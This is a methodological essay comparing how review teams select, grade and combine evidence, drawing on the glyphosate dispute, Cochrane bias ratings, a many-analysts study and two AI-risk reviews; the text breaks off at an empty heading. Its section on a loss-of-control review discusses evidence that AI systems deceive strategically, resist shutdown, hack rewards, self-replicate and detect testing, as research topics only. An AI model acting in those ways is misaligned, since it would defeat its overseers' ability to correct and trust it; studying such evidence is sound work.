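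The figures for animal studies come from *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017) by Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, who work for EFSA and the German agency that drafted the EU assessment. By their count, the corrected covered area is 7/12 (58%) for the animal studies and 100% for the studies of people. IARC and EFSA therefore shared more of their evidence than the vitamin D reviewers did, but still reached opposite verdicts.

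Each rule about which documents to use had a drawback. IARC (2015) defends using only public data because independent scientists can check them. But it left out some industry studies because the public had access only to summary tables, which lacked enough detail. EFSA could read the full reports, but Portier, Armstrong and colleagues (2016) object that outsiders could not verify its reading. Their paper, *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, is a defence of IARC by more than 90 scientists. The choice of documents also affected the balance of results. According to *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, US and EU regulators relied mostly on company-run tests for DNA damage, about 1% of which were positive. IARC used mainly published studies and found "strong" evidence of such damage.

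Tarazona and colleagues attribute the different verdicts partly to the five extra animal studies, which allowed EFSA to check whether a finding in one study recurred in others. But Portier and colleagues read the additional studies as support for IARC. One of IARC's two mouse studies had shown kidney tumours in 1 of 49 untreated males, and in 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50 males at increasing doses. Two of the studies that IARC had not used also showed a rising trend in kidney tumours. The EU assessors had rejected one of these two because a virus had probably infected the mice. Portier and colleagues counted it among the additional evidence and Tarazona and colleagues did not, so the two sides disagree about which studies IARC was missing.

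IARC and EFSA also interpreted the kidney tumours in one study differently. A trend test checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all the groups, while a pairwise test compares one treated group with the untreated one. The trend was statistically significant, but none of the pairwise comparisons was. IARC counted the trend as evidence of cancer. EFSA discounted it, partly because of the pairwise results and partly because the tumours appeared at extremely high doses, at which general poisoning might have caused them.

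The assessors formally considered the same studies of people but used them differently. A case–control study compares the past exposure of people who have a disease with that of people who don't, while a cohort study follows people over time. Portier and colleagues point out that the German draft classed every case–control study as "not reliable". That left a single cohort study, which had found no link between glyphosate and the cancer non-Hodgkin lymphoma. It had only 92 cases of the disease, compared with 650 in a combined analysis of American case–control studies, and had followed most participants for less than seven years. Tarazona and colleagues reply that the case–control results were inconsistent and that a cohort study deserves more weight. Accepting a study and then labelling it unreliable affects the verdict in much the same way as excluding it under the inclusion rules.

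Many accounts of this dispute say that the two bodies simply answered different questions. IARC assesses hazard, which is whether something can cause cancer at all. Regulators also assess risk, which is how likely harm is at the levels people encounter. *What is the IARC?*, a page by the Australian pesticide regulator APVMA, takes this view and warns against comparing the two directly. EFSA's *Glyphosate* (2015) instead attributes the disagreement mainly to IARC's having also considered commercial weedkillers, whose other ingredients may be toxic. IARC rejects this explanation and states that it found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals given pure glyphosate.

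Neither explanation is entirely convincing. EFSA's verdict on cancer was about hazard too, so the two bodies answered the same question on this point. The committee that assesses hazards for the EU's chemicals agency has also sided with EFSA. It did so again in September 2026 after considering a new rat study that had found several types of tumour (Henderson, *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*, 2026). Participants in a workshop described in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* concluded that neither the different mandates nor the other ingredients in commercial products were a main reason for the split, and that how each body read the animal studies mattered more. The mandates did influence what each body looked at, though. IARC considered commercial products because farmers are exposed to them, while EFSA left them to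 national authorities.

New analyses have not settled whether glyphosate causes cancer. In November 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses that link glyphosate to cancer (Center for Biological Diversity, *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer*, 2026). Health Nerd replied within days that the analyses contain no new data (*Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, 2026).

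### What counts as evidence about AI

Much of the evidence about AI risk appears outside peer-reviewed journals. Researchers post preprints, developers publish system cards (documents that describe a new model and the tests they ran on it), and outside evaluators publish reports on their own websites. Some important arguments and results appear only in blog posts. If a review team accepts only peer-reviewed papers, other specialists will have checked its evidence, but much of that evidence will concern models that developers have since replaced. Accepting all sources brings in newer evidence of very uneven quality.

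AI developers, like the pesticide companies in the glyphosate dispute, hold test results that outsiders cannot see. A synthesis that followed IARC's rule would ignore these results. Under the EU's rule, the writers would read them, but nobody else could check their interpretation. The distinction between hazard and risk also applies to AI. A test in which a model helps to plan a cyberattack is evidence of hazard, meaning that the model can do harm, while an estimate of how often criminals will succeed with the model is evidence about risk. A team that accepts only one of these kinds of evidence will probably rank risks differently from a team that accepts only the other.

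The volume of material makes search and inclusion choices harder. The preprint server arXiv reports receiving 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in a typical month two years earlier. Most are irrelevant to any one question, since they cover physics, mathematics and other fields as well as AI, but the monthly total is still about five times the 7,945 records that the AI Risk Repository team screened for its whole search. Cut-off dates also matter more, because an AI review with a two-year-old search may have missed several generations of models, while a medical review of the same age may have missed a few trials.

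Nobody appears to have measured how much two independent syntheses of AI risk overlap in their evidence, so these expectations are inferences from other fields. The repository allows a partial check because its developers recorded how they found each document.

### Hand-picked or systematic selection

The case for letting experts pick the documents is stronger for AI than for medicine. Without recommendations, the repository's list of documents would have been less than half as long. Experts know about reports that no database indexes, and they can discard weak work much faster than two people screening thousands of abstracts. The two centres that Thompson and colleagues compared agreed fairly well on what was essential, and AI experts may too.

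However, recommendations could make a second team's list very different. Suppose the second team also had 74 documents and found the same 34 through searches and citations, but its 40 recommended documents were all different. The two lists would share 34 of 114 documents, a corrected covered area of about 30%. If half of the recommended documents matched, the figure would be 57%. Nobody has tried to compile a second repository, so the true figure could fall inside or outside this range.

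People also tend to recommend work from their own circle. Researchers who study catastrophic risks and those who study discrimination or privacy may read largely different literatures. If so, a team with contacts in only one group will receive a one-sided list, and following citations won't correct it, because authors who read within their own circle will also cite within it. Experts who know what the documents found can also favour those that support their own views, even unintentionally, and readers can't see which documents the experts left out.

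Systematic selection reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. All seven vitamin D teams stated their rules, but three still omitted eligible trials without explanation. A team that knows its field can also foresee which studies a rule will exclude, so it may do some of its hand-picking when it writes the rules. Many syntheses that look systematic are also partly hand-picked. IARC cited every study it included in its sections on cancer in people and animals, but used "representative studies" in its sections on exposure and on how glyphosate might cause cancer.

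For AI, the most defensible approach is probably to combine a systematic search with recommendations and record who suggested each document. A team can then check whether its verdict changes when it leaves out the recommended documents. It can also publish its list before it reaches a verdict. Aidala (2026), in *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency released its search of the literature on glyphosate and human health for public comment in August 2026. This gives outsiders a chance to name missing studies.

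### How the categories limit what experts can rank

Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from the documents in the repository, about 23 per document, and assigned each risk to only one category. A document that divides its subject finely contributes more entries than one that describes the same dangers in broad terms, so a risk can look prominent partly because a few authors split it into many entries. Counting the documents that mention each risk avoids this problem, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as a full chapter.

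Coders must assign each risk to one category, even when it fits several. For example, a government that uses AI to flood its population with propaganda is both spreading false information and concentrating power, and the repository has a category for each. One coder might choose the first and another the second. If coders differ consistently on such cases, the totals for both categories will depend on who did the coding, even though the documents are the same.

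How the categories are drawn matters more. The repository groups weapons with cyberattacks, and inequality with unemployment. Suppose a team ranks categories by number of entries, and weapons have 50, cyberattacks have 45, and the largest other category has 70. Weapons and cyberattacks rank first if they are combined, with 95 entries, but both fall behind the category with 70 if they are separated. A government that funds work on the top category would then spend its money on something else, even though the evidence is the same.

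An expert panel that rates each category faces a similar difficulty. Experts who are very worried about cyberattacks but less worried about weapons can't show this in a single rating for both, and readers can't tell which danger produced a high score. Splitting the category would give each danger its own score and might put both, one or neither in the top five. The 272 experts who later rated the repository's 24 categories could disagree about their order, but the categories were set before the experts began.

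## How grading and combining the evidence changes the verdict

Two teams that use the same documents and categories must still decide how much to trust each piece of evidence and how to combine the evidence into one verdict. The two reviews of rhBMP-2 grouped the patients differently. A much larger experiment in the social sciences suggests that such differences are common.

### Many analysts with the same data

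In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) recruited 457 analysts to re-examine 100 published claims, each from a different study chosen at random from work published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts received each claim and the original data. Each analyst chose their own method and reported one main result.

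The team converted the results to Cohen's d, a common scale that expresses an effect in standard deviations. Of the 396 reanalyses that allowed this conversion, only 34% came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20. Conclusions were more stable. Of all 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for just 34 of the 100 claims, though this is a strict test because one dissenter is enough to fail it.

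If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of supporting the original claim, five analysts would all have supported about 22 claims in 100. The actual number is higher, which means that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable method, while others depend heavily on which method the analyst chooses. The type of study explains part of this. Aczel and colleagues found full agreement on 47% of the claims from experiments but only 27% of those from observational studies, where analysts usually have more variables to deal with. Researchers mostly have to rely on observation to study AI risks such as job losses, so we should expect more disagreement about those than about the results of controlled tests.

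The results offer little evidence that the dissenting analysts were less competent. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly departed from the original about as often as the others, but this is a weak test because most rated themselves near the top of the scale. Other researchers also checked a subset of the analyses. Full agreement was, if anything, slightly less common among the analyses they considered high quality than among those they considered medium quality.

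The experiment could have overstated the problem, because some analysts may have wanted to find something new. It could also have understated it, because all the analysts had the original paper and may have followed its approach, and because Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not get or whose results they could not reproduce. The reanalyses also produced smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the originals. Aczel and colleagues think that preregistration, in which researchers commit to a method in advance, would stop authors from picking the most flattering analysis. They do not expect it to reduce disagreement much, because a second team could just as reasonably commit to a different method.

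One might hope to settle the matter by averaging the analysts' answers. The average itself is reasonable, but the usual formulas make it look far too precise, as Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*. A standard meta-analysis treats every estimate as new data, so its uncertainty shrinks towards zero as estimates accumulate. Twenty-five analysts of one dataset have no more data than one analyst. If each estimate has a standard error s, and the analysts' choices add a spread of τ, the standard error of the average of K estimates should be

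√(s² + τ²/K)

With s = 0.15, τ = 0.10 and 25 analysts, this gives 0.151. The standard formula gives 0.036, which would make a very uncertain effect look well established. Policymakers can make the same mistake informally by treating five syntheses from separate teams as five independent confirmations when they rest largely on the same studies.

### Rating how far to trust each study

Cochrane's current tool for grading randomised trials rates each trial on five sources of bias. In *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (2024), Higgins, Savović and colleagues set the overall rating at the worst of the five, though reviewers may override this default if they justify the change.

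Two groups of raters could reach very different results with the previous version of the tool. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers When Applying the Cochrane Risk of Bias Tool in Physical Therapy Trials* compares two sets of ratings for 108 trials. Agreement on the overall rating was almost exactly at chance level (κ = 0.02). The Cochrane reviewers rated 66 trials at high risk of bias, while the outside reviewers gave that rating to 31. A team that excluded high-risk trials would therefore keep 42 trials using the Cochrane reviewers' ratings and 77 using the outside reviewers' ratings. Most of the disagreement was between "high" and "unclear", so the two groups probably differed over how harshly to judge trials with incomplete reports.

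Agreement between raters is still low with the current version of the tool. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters apply it to 70 trials, and the kappa for the overall rating was 0.16. The raters had followed the official guidance but had not practised together, according to the group's earlier abstract, *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool for randomized trials*.

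Practice helps raters agree, but it takes time. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) spent about 40 hours rating five trials and writing detailed instructions for a review of cannabis treatments for multiple sclerosis. With the instructions, kappa on those five trials rose from −0.15 to 0.11, and it was 0.42 on the remaining 11. However, these figures measure agreement within one team. A second team would write its own instructions and might agree just as well internally on different ratings.

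Agreement also depends on what the raters have to judge. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database (PEDro) scale* compares ratings that different reviews gave to the same trials. Kappa was 0.82 on whether trial staff could have foreseen which treatment the next patient would get, but −0.04 on whether patients and staff knew who received which treatment. Raters can often find the answer to the first question in the trial's article. The second requires them to judge how much it matters that patients know their treatment, since in physical therapy they nearly always do.

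### Turning ratings into one grade

After reviewers rate the separate qualities of the evidence, they have to combine the ratings. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012) tested this step for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach to Grading the Strength of Evidence*. They gave 22 experienced reviewers the same summaries of evidence on ten outcomes of treatment with antidepressants or arthritis drugs. For each outcome, the reviewers scored the evidence on risk of bias, consistency between studies, directness (whether the studies address the actual question) and precision, then graded its overall strength as high, moderate, low or insufficient.

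Berkman and colleagues measured agreement with AC1, which corrects for chance like kappa but is less affected when raters use one category most of the time. For randomised trials, agreement on the separate scores ranged from 0.23 for precision to 0.73 for directness. Agreement on the overall grade was only 0.20, and agreement on the separate scores did not predict it. Before discussion, two colleagues from the same institution gave the same grade 46% of the time. After each pair discussed its grades, agreement between pairs was still only 0.24.

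The combining step thus produced disagreement of its own, because the agency let reviewers weigh the four aspects differently. The reviewers agreed much more on the one outcome where they had a meta-analysis result. They had the most trouble when weighing trials against observational studies, or when the evidence seemed to show no difference. However, the exercise put them at some artificial disadvantage, because they had not chosen the studies and did not know how the original teams had judged the quality of the observational ones.

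Other tests have found closer agreement. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (2023) summarises earlier research on GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of evidence, and puts the likely agreement in Cochrane reviews between fair and substantial. Reviewers on the same team can agree closely. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026), one reviewer and three colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.75 on GRADE ratings. Such a figure in a published review measures how well those colleagues agreed, and is much weaker evidence of what a different team would have decided.

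Most evidence about AI is the kind that gave Berkman's reviewers trouble. Researchers define the same property differently, test different models in different settings, and rarely produce results that anyone could sensibly pool. A written rule for combining ratings would at least remove the freedom Berkman's reviewers had in combining them.

### Grading the evidence on loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use such a rule in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which assesses how good the experimental evidence for loss of control is. They define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It is one of the four systemic risks that developers must assess under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

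Eight properties come from published accounts of how loss of control might happen. Agency is the ability to pursue goals and carry out plans independently. Autonomous replication means a system copies itself to other machines and keeps the copies running. Goal misgeneralization means a system learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Reward hacking means a system exploits flaws in its training reward, and self-preservation means it resists shutdown. Situational awareness is a system's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Strategic deception means creating false beliefs in others to achieve a goal. The eighth is persuasion.

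Uuk and colleagues found 19 studies through existing surveys, notably the International AI Safety Report, and through online searches up to August 2025. They favoured influential studies and those that explicitly discussed loss of control, and left out most blog posts and narrow studies. They say they chose studies by hand because a keyword search of such a scattered literature would return many irrelevant papers and still miss important ones.

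They also acknowledge that influential studies tend to have striking positive results. They think this bias pushes against their cautious verdict, because even a favourable selection of studies produced only weak support. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the evidence is stronger than reported, but not to anyone who thinks it is weaker, since a team that included more negative results might have marked some properties lower.

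Three authors then scored each study separately on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property and not something similar, such as memorised answers. Content validity is whether it covers all the important aspects of the property. External validity is whether the result would hold in real use. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. Some studies bear on several properties, so the 19 studies produced 25 assessments and 75 scores.

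The rules for combining the scores have two steps. First, each assessment gets a label:

- If any of the three scores is "insufficient", the label is "speculative".
- If at least two scores are "reasonable" and none is "insufficient", the label is "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on whether the study found evidence for or against the property.
- In all other cases, the label is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

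The labels given to the studies of each property then determine the property's overall label. "Highly plausible" requires at least one highly plausible study and none that points even weakly the other way. "Weakly plausible" applies if the best evidence is weakly plausible and that direction is "dominant or uncontested". The same conditions apply in reverse to the "implausible" labels. A property is "speculative" if all its studies are, or if the evidence conflicts, for example when there are weakly plausible and weakly implausible studies "in roughly equal numbers". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is.

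Uuk and colleagues also estimated how the labels would change with a stricter (conservative) or more lenient (generous) rater. The table's second column counts the assessments for and against each property, excluding speculative ones.

| Property | For / against | Conservative | Baseline | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
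| Goal misgeneralization | 1 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 2 / 3 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
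| Strategic deception | 4 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Every property's label changes across the three columns, and the label for situational awareness changes direction. Some rows share evidence. Both studies that support self-preservation also count towards strategic deception, so a flaw in either study would weaken both verdicts.

### What happened to the raters' disagreements

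The three raters gave the same score in 45 of the 75 cases, and two raters picked at random agreed 73% of the time. Uuk and colleagues report a low kappa of 0.24 and a quite high AC1 of 0.67. Both coefficients are calculated from the 73% figure, but they correct for chance agreement differently. Because 79% of all scores were "proceed with caution", the estimated chance agreement is 64% under kappa and 18% under AC1. Neither coefficient is wrong, but readers would get very different impressions of the raters' agreement depending on which one they saw.

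Uuk and colleagues do not report which label each rater's scores would produce alone, but anyone can work this out by applying their rules to the published scores. All three raters' scores lead to the same label in only 9 of the 25 assessments, with a kappa of about 0.07. Agreement falls when scores are turned into labels, much as it did for Berkman's reviewers, because one "insufficient" score out of three is enough to make a study speculative.

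Most of the disagreement disappears at the next step, where the three raters' scores lead to the same label for seven of the eight properties. One rater's scores would make the eighth, persuasion, speculative. One uncontested weakly plausible study is enough to make a property weakly plausible, so it often doesn't matter if the raters disagree about the other studies. Medical review teams likewise differ in many steps but seldom in a coarse verdict. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because a scale that gives six of eight properties the same label can't help a regulator much in deciding which of the six to address first.

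The majority vote can also produce a label that most of the raters would not have given. The best-rated study in the review, by Phuong and colleagues, tested models for situational awareness and found that they mostly lacked it. The three raters scored it as follows:

| | Construct | Content | External | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Reasonable | Caution | Caution | Weakly implausible |
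| Reviewer 2 | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |
| Reviewer 3 | Caution | Reasonable | Caution | Weakly implausible |
| Majority | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues took the reviewers' vote on each score separately, which made this study the only one of the 19 to earn a "highly" label. If the reviewers had voted on the label itself, it would have been "weakly implausible". Voting had the opposite effect on two studies of strategic deception. Reviewer 2's scores would have made one highly plausible and reviewer 3's would have done the same for the other, but in each case the other two reviewers outvoted them.

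### Changing the rules for combining scores

Uuk and colleagues varied how strict the raters were but left testing other rules to future work. The calculations below apply other rules to their published scores.

The label for situational awareness depends on what "roughly equal numbers" means. Three assessments are against the property and two are for it. Uuk and colleagues treat that as a clear enough majority and call the property weakly implausible. If three to two counts as roughly equal, the label becomes speculative. A literal reading of the rule supports the speculative label, because the rule compares only the weakly plausible and weakly implausible studies, and there are two of each. The third study against rates the property highly implausible, so it falls outside that comparison.

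If a study's label depended on the majority of its three scores instead of the worst one, four speculative studies would become weakly plausible. One of these supports situational awareness, which would then have three assessments on each side and would be speculative on any reading. No other property would change. Cochrane's practice of using the worst rating is a precedent for the original rule, and it makes sense because even a realistic test is not much use if it measures the wrong thing. But a competent team could choose either rule. It could also reasonably require at least two non-speculative studies before calling a property plausible, which would move goal misgeneralization to speculative.

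Two entries in the generous column do not follow from the published rules. For situational awareness, a generous rater could accept the one speculative study in its favour, but the three studies against it would still make the result speculative. To reach "weakly plausible", the rater would have to be generous to the studies in favour and strict with those against. For strategic deception, the rules forbid "highly plausible" if any study points even weakly the other way, and one does. If we apply the rules literally, strategic deception keeps the same label in all three columns and situational awareness never becomes plausible.

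In the conservative column, stricter scoring oddly strengthens the verdict on situational awareness, because it downgrades the studies in favour to speculative but leaves the study by Phuong and colleagues unchanged. If the strict rater also lowered one of that study's two "reasonable" scores, the property would stay weakly implausible.

Uuk and colleagues describe the columns as a plausible range, so these entries are not arithmetical slips in the usual sense. The team used an AI model to explore alternative judgements, and two team members made the final decisions. The entries show how much judgement remains even when a team writes its rules down. A multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable combination of choices, would separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the rules.

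The difference between "weakly implausible" and "speculative" could affect funding. An official who reads "weakly implausible" may conclude that researchers have looked for situational awareness and mostly not found it, and fund something else. If the official reads "speculative" instead, they would understand that the question is open. Uuk and colleagues themselves do not want anyone to dismiss the property, and recommend it as the first priority for better measurement.

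### Studies published after the search

The search ended in August 2025 and covered models available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues describe these models as a generation behind the most capable systems and note that several of the eight properties have been increasing. The rules for grading and combining evidence make it easy to see how much a newer study could change the verdict.

The verdict on situational awareness is again the easiest to change. One new weakly plausible study from 2026 would bring the count to three on each side and make the property speculative. Autonomous replication has one assessment on each side, so one new study in favour would make it weakly plausible, if two to one counts as a majority, as three to two did. Strategic deception would need three new studies against it just to even the count.

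Negative results also go out of date faster than positive ones, because more capable models can probably do what their predecessors could and may succeed where they failed. Of the three studies against situational awareness, two date from 2024 and the third from 2025. By the end of 2026, "weakly implausible" therefore described old models and was a poor guide to whether current ones could tell that someone was testing them.

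### Would an outside team give the same scores?

All three raters had co-written the review, so they had discussed its aims and shared its definitions. AI models also gave them criticisms of each study. The models assigned no scores, and the raters first analysed the studies on their own, but Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not strictly separate the scoring from these criticisms. Shared criticisms could make the raters agree more than outsiders would. The conservative and generous raters are hypothetical, so the range in the table is Uuk and colleagues' own estimate of how far others might differ. The medical tests suggest that real outsiders could differ by more.

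Uuk and colleagues reply that nobody can validate their rules directly, because there is no independent measure of how plausible loss of control is. They therefore publish the scoring guide, the rules and all the scores so that others can inspect them, change them and add new studies. This is a strong defence of their openness, and nobody could have recalculated their labels without the published material. But outsiders who rescored the same 19 studies would only be repeating the method. A team that began with only the question might choose other properties or studies, or might base its verdict on the single best experiment instead of counting studies.

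## How question wording and scales shape an expert ranking of AI risks

Uuk and colleagues had 19 studies to grade, but members of an expert panel usually answer from memory and judgement. The result therefore depends heavily on exactly what the organisers ask, what scale they offer and how they average the replies. Saeri and colleagues explain most of these choices for their Delphi study of AI risks and report results on several measures, so readers can change one choice at a time and see how the ranking changes.

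### How the panel worked

A core team of five at MIT and the University of Queensland recruited participants for the Saeri et al. study through a database of experts, nominations by colleagues, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Candidates needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people the team contacted through the database or a colleague's nomination, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The whole panel had 272 members from 37 countries.

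The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed them all. Experts could give reasons for their ratings, and the team shared these reasons anonymously in the next round. The later questionnaires already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave those answers unchanged.

Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, they were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from that risk over the next five years. They answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

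The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, democracy and the environment. Two of the ten were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
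| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. This rule keeps out uninformed guesses, but each risk's score then comes from a different group of people, and one risk can outrank another partly because its raters are generally more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about the risks they work on.

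### Five risks within 0.05 points

To get a risk's mean severity, the team numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighted by the points each level received. These risks had the highest scores under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Experts claiming knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 120 |
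| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 71 |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" means that AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands.

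First and fifth place are only 0.05 apart, which is how much an expert's own score changes when they move five of their 100 points up by one level. If one of the 71 people who rated false information went from certain that the harm would be minor to certain that it would be catastrophic, the group's mean would rise by 3/71, or about 0.04. If two people did so, false information would move into first place.

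The chances of catastrophe differ more, although all five intervals overlap. Two results can differ even when their intervals overlap. If we treat the raters of dangerous capabilities and those of false information as separate groups, their intervals imply a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points for the difference. The observed difference is 8.7 points, so it is probably more than noise. The difference of 4.9 points between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics could easily be chance. We can therefore distinguish the top of this list from the bottom, but not one place from the next.

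### Equal averages, unequal dangers

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity but different chances of catastrophe. Two invented risks show how far apart such pairs can be:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Risk B | 10% | 15% | 25% | 15% | 35% | 3.5 |

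The mean for risk A is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5. The mean for risk B is also 3.5 (0.1 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.35 × 5). But catastrophe, a score of 5, is three and a half times as likely from B (35%) as from A (10%).

The average hides this because every step up the scale adds one point. Going from severe to catastrophic counts the same as going from negligible to minor, although a catastrophic loss starts at $100 billion and a minor one at $10,000. If each outcome costs only the minimum for its level, the expected loss is about $10 billion for A and $35 billion for B, nearly all of it from the catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues cite the advice in an international risk-management standard to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. If impact means money or lives, a ranking by the chance of catastrophe follows that advice more closely than a ranking by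 mean severity.

A third measure, the chance of at least substantial harm, reverses the order. It is 100% for A and 75% for B. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* plots average severity against this chance. An agency that wants to prevent certain, moderate harm would start with A, while one that wants to prevent disasters would start with B, and both choices would be consistent with the experts' answers.

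The study's own publications rank risks by different measures. The paper lists its top five by mean severity, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* ranks by the chance of catastrophe by default and lets users switch to other measures. It describes that figure as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", which is misleading because experts divided points among severity levels rather than choosing one. An average of 20% can mean that every expert gave catastrophe 20 points, or that a fifth of them gave it 100 and the rest gave it none. In the second case, the median would be zero. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how many points to give catastrophe, so the choice between mean and median could also matter a great deal.

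### Changing the measure

The next table shows how six risks rank on four measures. A dash means the risk is outside the top five on that measure.

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations | Among experts' top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | – |
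| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% | – |
| Environmental harm | – | 17% | 12% | – |

The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site. These figures deserve a little caution because PPC Land also names fraud as the experts' most common concern, while weapons and cyberattacks rank first in the paper.

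False information drops the most when risks are ranked by the chance of catastrophe. It falls from fifth place to eighth at best, because environmental harm, governance failure and AI systems that pursue their own goals move above it, and the four risks above it in the table stay there.

The ranking also depends on the scenario. Experts give competitive dynamics and environmental harm almost the same chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but with mitigations their estimate falls to 7% for competitive dynamics and only to 12% for environmental harm. Inequality and unemployment, at 11%, also enters the top five with mitigations. A government that already plans to regulate AI might reasonably prefer this second ranking, since it shows which dangers experts expect to remain.

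Experts had to decide what "pragmatic mitigations" meant. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because a precise one, such as a percentage of national income, could have anchored experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. When experts assumed these mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. One panellist noticed that the typical change in probability was about five points and wondered how much of it came from a habit of choosing round numbers. The drop was largest for some of the risks with the highest starting values, but these had the most room to fall, so the larger drops are only weak evidence that those risks are easier to reduce.

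Finally, the team asked every expert to select up to three risks that concerned them most. In the resulting top five, disinformation and the loss of a shared reality replaced competitive dynamics and false information. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only about a quarter of the lists, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if everyone had picked three at random. Four or five votes separated second place from fifth.

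Overreliance on AI ranks 8th by concern and 20th by severity, the largest difference the paper mentions. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may name risks outside their field because those risks come easily to mind, or that they may care about things the severity scale leaves out. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the two rankings differ in both the question and who answered it. All experts could name overreliance as a concern, but only the 111 who claimed to know about it could rate its severity. Counting only the concerns of those 111 would separate the effect of the question from that of the respondents, and the study's public data should allow this.

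Three risks rank in the top five on mean severity, the chance of catastrophe with mitigations, and concern: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization. This is the best-supported part of the ranking, as we would expect random lists to share only one risk. But the agreement is weaker than that comparison suggests because the first two risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs to both.

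### Where catastrophe begins

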